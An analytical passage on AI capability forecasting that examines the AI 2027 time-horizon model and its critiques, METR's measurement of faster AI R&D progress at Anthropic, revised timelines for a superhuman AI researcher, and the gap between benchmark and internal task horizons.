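That correction makes sense for an imaginary AI far weaker than the real one, but less so for a measurement error. Suppose METR's tasks doubled every model's measured horizon. The observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months, and correcting the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes would delay the 10-year horizon by only 0.8 months. Shifting the curve as well would delay it by five months. The first graph on the AI 2027 website contained an error of this size, showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

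titotal objected that the simulation treated both the 15-minute start and the 10 per cent shrinkage as exact. AI Futures Project thought that uncertainty in the starting horizon would have little effect, and the calculation supports this. The shrinkage is another matter. Reducing it to 5 per cent moves the date of an infinite horizon from 45 months to 90, and increasing it to 15 per cent moves it to 30. Lifland later added uncertainty about this rate to the model.

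### Disputes about the slope

titotal also objected to using a recent doubling time for a long-run forecast, since growth on a graph like Moore's is often temporarily faster or slower than the trend. The later evidence favours the forecasters here. A doubling time of 4.5 months is about 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR calculated for models since 2023, and slower than METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months.

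Evidence that the doubling time is short doesn't show that it will keep shrinking, though. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they were nearly indistinguishable over the past. One used the AI 2027 formula, with each doubling taking 8.4 per cent less time than the last, and gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

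AI Futures Project mainly argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if developers can build one by a finite date, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon is reasonable, because it would literally mean completing a task that would take a person forever. Even if AI Futures Project is right about the endpoint, the argument does not show when the acceleration starts or that each doubling should be 10 per cent shorter.

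Another argument is that long tasks depend more on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks might require less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. titotal thinks the opposite is at least as likely for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from.

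To test his intuition, Lifland estimated how much easier later doublings should be before checking what the estimates implied for the formula. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a shrinkage of about 7 per cent per doubling, while comparing weeks with years gave about 30 per cent. He therefore thought the formula accelerated too quickly at short horizons compared with long ones, but he found no better formula that was similarly simple.

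The two sides also disagreed about leaving GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the website's graph. According to titotal, the omission made the curve look better than it was. AI Futures Project replied that the short tasks used for those models seemed qualitatively different from METR's later ones. This is a fair reason to give the older measurements less weight, but removing them makes it harder to see when a curve doesn't fit past data.

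titotal's most consequential discovery came from running the model backwards. According to the simulation, AI had made research about 1.1 times as fast by 2025, but it gave a figure of only 0.6 for 2022. That would mean AI was slowing research down, contrary to what the forecasters believed. The cause was the way the code filled in values between the present multiplier of 1.1 and Lifland's estimate of 8.5 for a superhuman coder.

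The code took the geometric mean of the two multipliers at the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this calculation only to the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting this error in the middle of the calculation delayed the median date by nine months, far more than doubling the starting horizon would have. After the team made all the corrections and improvements prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of its own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30.

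AI Futures Project preferred its second method, which starts when AI reaches the level of the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. titotal found that this method repeats much of the time-horizon calculation from a later starting date. The forecasters had to guess the horizon, the doubling time and the effect of AI on research at that future date, so the method replaced a measured starting point with an estimated one.

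### The December 2025 model

The model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025 kept the shrinking formula but made each doubling depend on effective compute instead of calendar time. If growth in effective compute slows because companies run short of money or researchers, the horizon now takes longer to double. Website visitors can adjust the settings and see how the forecast changes.

The central estimate of the shrinkage fell from 10 per cent to 8, and Lifland's estimate of the current doubling time rose from 4.5 months to about 5.5. If effective compute grew steadily, the limit would be 69 months (5.5/0.08) instead of 45. The forecast still depended heavily on the shrinkage. When one user removed it, the date for an "automated coder", the new model's equivalent milestone, moved to 2042.

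The longer doubling time soon looked too cautious, because METR's TH1.1 results a month later pointed to a shorter one.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The forecast's next large revision came from a measurement of growth rather than a new horizon. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews.

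METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline covered about nineteen months, though Cotra's summary describes it as the previous twelve months.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's recent rate of improvement was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

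An error that all the scores share does not affect a ratio of two slopes, but an error only in the earlier period can change the ratio a lot, because METR divides by the earlier slope. If the recent rate is correct, raising the earlier rate by 36 per cent would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4.

METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. nostalgebraist's analysis suggests another possible explanation, which is that OpenAI's progress had already sped up in 2024, so a baseline that includes its models contains some of the faster growth.

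### A jump or a steeper line

A jump at Anthropic's Mythos models could also have raised the measured growth rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that data from the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with the same slope before and after it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

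METR's graph also includes unreleased models, which continue the steeper trend after the first Mythos model. If that model had marked only a one-time jump, later scores should have grown at the old rate from a higher level. Including recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

These extra points may contain less information than you would expect from their number. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and scores within 1.6 to 1.7 points of theirs, a gap of about three weeks on METR's recent trend of about 29 points a year. Each may be a different version of the public model it matches, though METR's public graph does not identify the internal models.

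dprkay, whose fit combined a jump with a steeper slope, also plotted the model families separately. The lines for different families cannot all continue. Recent Opus models improve by 34.8 points a year, while the more capable Mythos models improve by 27 to 29. Either the Opus line must flatten or the Mythos line must steepen. dprkay suspects that Opus is partly catching up by learning from Mythos, and that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 before reaching about 2.

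*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR was much less certain about AI's contribution. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as an important cause.

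The public evidence cannot show whether the 80 per cent figure is right. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not necessarily end the disagreement.

### From METR's estimate to a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted the doubled pace and the 80 per cent guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Their figure matches a calculation that treats AI and other causes as multiplying each other:

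2^0.8 = 1.74

This calculation assigns AI 80 per cent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which gives an AI speed-up of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The other causes account for the remaining factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. Assigning AI 80 per cent of the extra speed instead would give 1.8, so the choice of method matters little here. The uncertainty in METR's two inputs matters more. For example, if AI caused only half of the acceleration, the AI speed-up would be 1.41.

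Lifland and colleagues placed a 1.7-fold speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

The low end of METR's range is mostly unsurprising. An overall pace of 1.3 gives an AI speed-up of 1.23, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. At the high end, an overall pace of 3 gives a speed-up of 2.41.

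The size of the speed-up in November also affects how fast it appears to be growing. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their forecast with an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The table starts from that figure and assumes that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. This simplified calculation is not their model, but it follows AI Futures Project's earlier assumption that each doubling of the extra speed is about equally difficult.

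| Overall pace in November 2026 | AI speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time of extra speed | Projected AI speed-up in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 27 months | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.31 | 10 months | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 3.2 months | 11 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.1 months | 71 |

The May figure is also uncertain, and would probably be lower if the November figure were 1.3. But a single year-long comparison can establish little about the following year. In the table, a range of 1.3 to 3 in the present pace becomes 1.3 to 71 in the projected AI speed-up, because the November estimate affects both the level and the slope.

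Lifland and colleagues found a related effect in their full model. They kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the forecast later, because growth between the two dates was slower than in most of the histories that matched only the November speed-up.

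They also used other methods. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and projections of how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated gave late 2027. Extending staff members' estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029.

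METR's report influenced the change most. The other projections provide some support, but several also use data about Anthropic or its staff's opinions, so they are not independent confirmations. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Cotra checked whether the doubled pace was plausible by estimating how much faster researchers would have to work. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require algorithmic progress to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the desired gain, or about 6 to 9 times.

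Allowing for uncertainty in the overall speed-up and AI's share of it widens Cotra's range for the labour speed-up to 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as research accelerates, so she suggested that the current figure might be about 10 times. This is surprisingly close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic staff informally reported from internal models. On the same assumptions, before the allowance for harder ideas, a 1.3-fold overall pace would require labour to speed up only 2 to 2.6 times, and a threefold pace would require 16 to 25 times. The staff estimates therefore fit METR's central figure better than they fit either extreme, although people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

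### A 33-fold gap at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks may also make current AI look more capable than it is in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figures are estimates of METR time horizons, converted from models' ECI scores.

At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one for the same model, a gap of about five doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, the horizon on real work reaches any given length about 18 months after the benchmark horizon does. The table applies the same calculation to Naam's other comparisons.

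| Horizon used for comparison | Company | Ratio to internal horizon | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, estimated from ECI | OpenAI | 33 | 5.0 | 18 months |
| Same model, estimated from ECI | Google | 41 | 5.4 | 19 months |
| AI 2027 scenario | OpenAI | 111 | 6.8 | 24 months |
| AI 2027 scenario | Google | 114 | 6.8 | 25 months |
| Frontier on 1 September, estimated from ECI | OpenAI | 133 | 7.1 | 25 months |
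| Frontier on 1 September, estimated from ECI | Google | 177 | 7.5 | 27 months |

The frontier estimate for 1 September was 26.7 hours, so the ratio of 133 puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes. This gap is large, but it equals only a little over two years of progress at the current benchmark pace. It would push back the forecast date for a superhuman coder without showing that progress towards one is slow.

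Some of the gap may arise because task length depends on whose working time is used. If OpenAI bases task lengths on staff who already know its code, a 5- to 18-fold difference in working time, like that between METR's contractors and maintainers, could account for two to four of the five doublings.

Naam's claim about the slope is a more serious challenge. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would imply, so the gap was widening. If real-work horizons doubled only once a year while benchmark horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would grow by 2.3 doublings a year. Real-work horizons that started 33 times shorter would then take five years, instead of 18 months, to reach the benchmark horizons' starting level.

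Four months is a short period for measuring a slope, however, because a 3.6-month doubling time would produce only a 2.2-fold increase. Changes in the kind of work staff give AI could hide much of that increase, especially if staff respond to better models by handing over harder tasks of the same length.

In an addendum, Naam answers three objections: that the ECI may be a poor measure for this purpose, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain a surprisingly large part of the level gap. If 15 per cent of tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Under METR's success curve with β at 1, this cuts the 80 per cent horizon to a quarter of its length, or by two doublings.

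But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. A lead at Anthropic would not explain slow growth within OpenAI either. An error in converting ECI scores could make the benchmark trend too steep, but it would not affect OpenAI's internal measurements. OpenAI would need to give successive models the same set of internal tasks to find out whether real-work horizons are growing more slowly.
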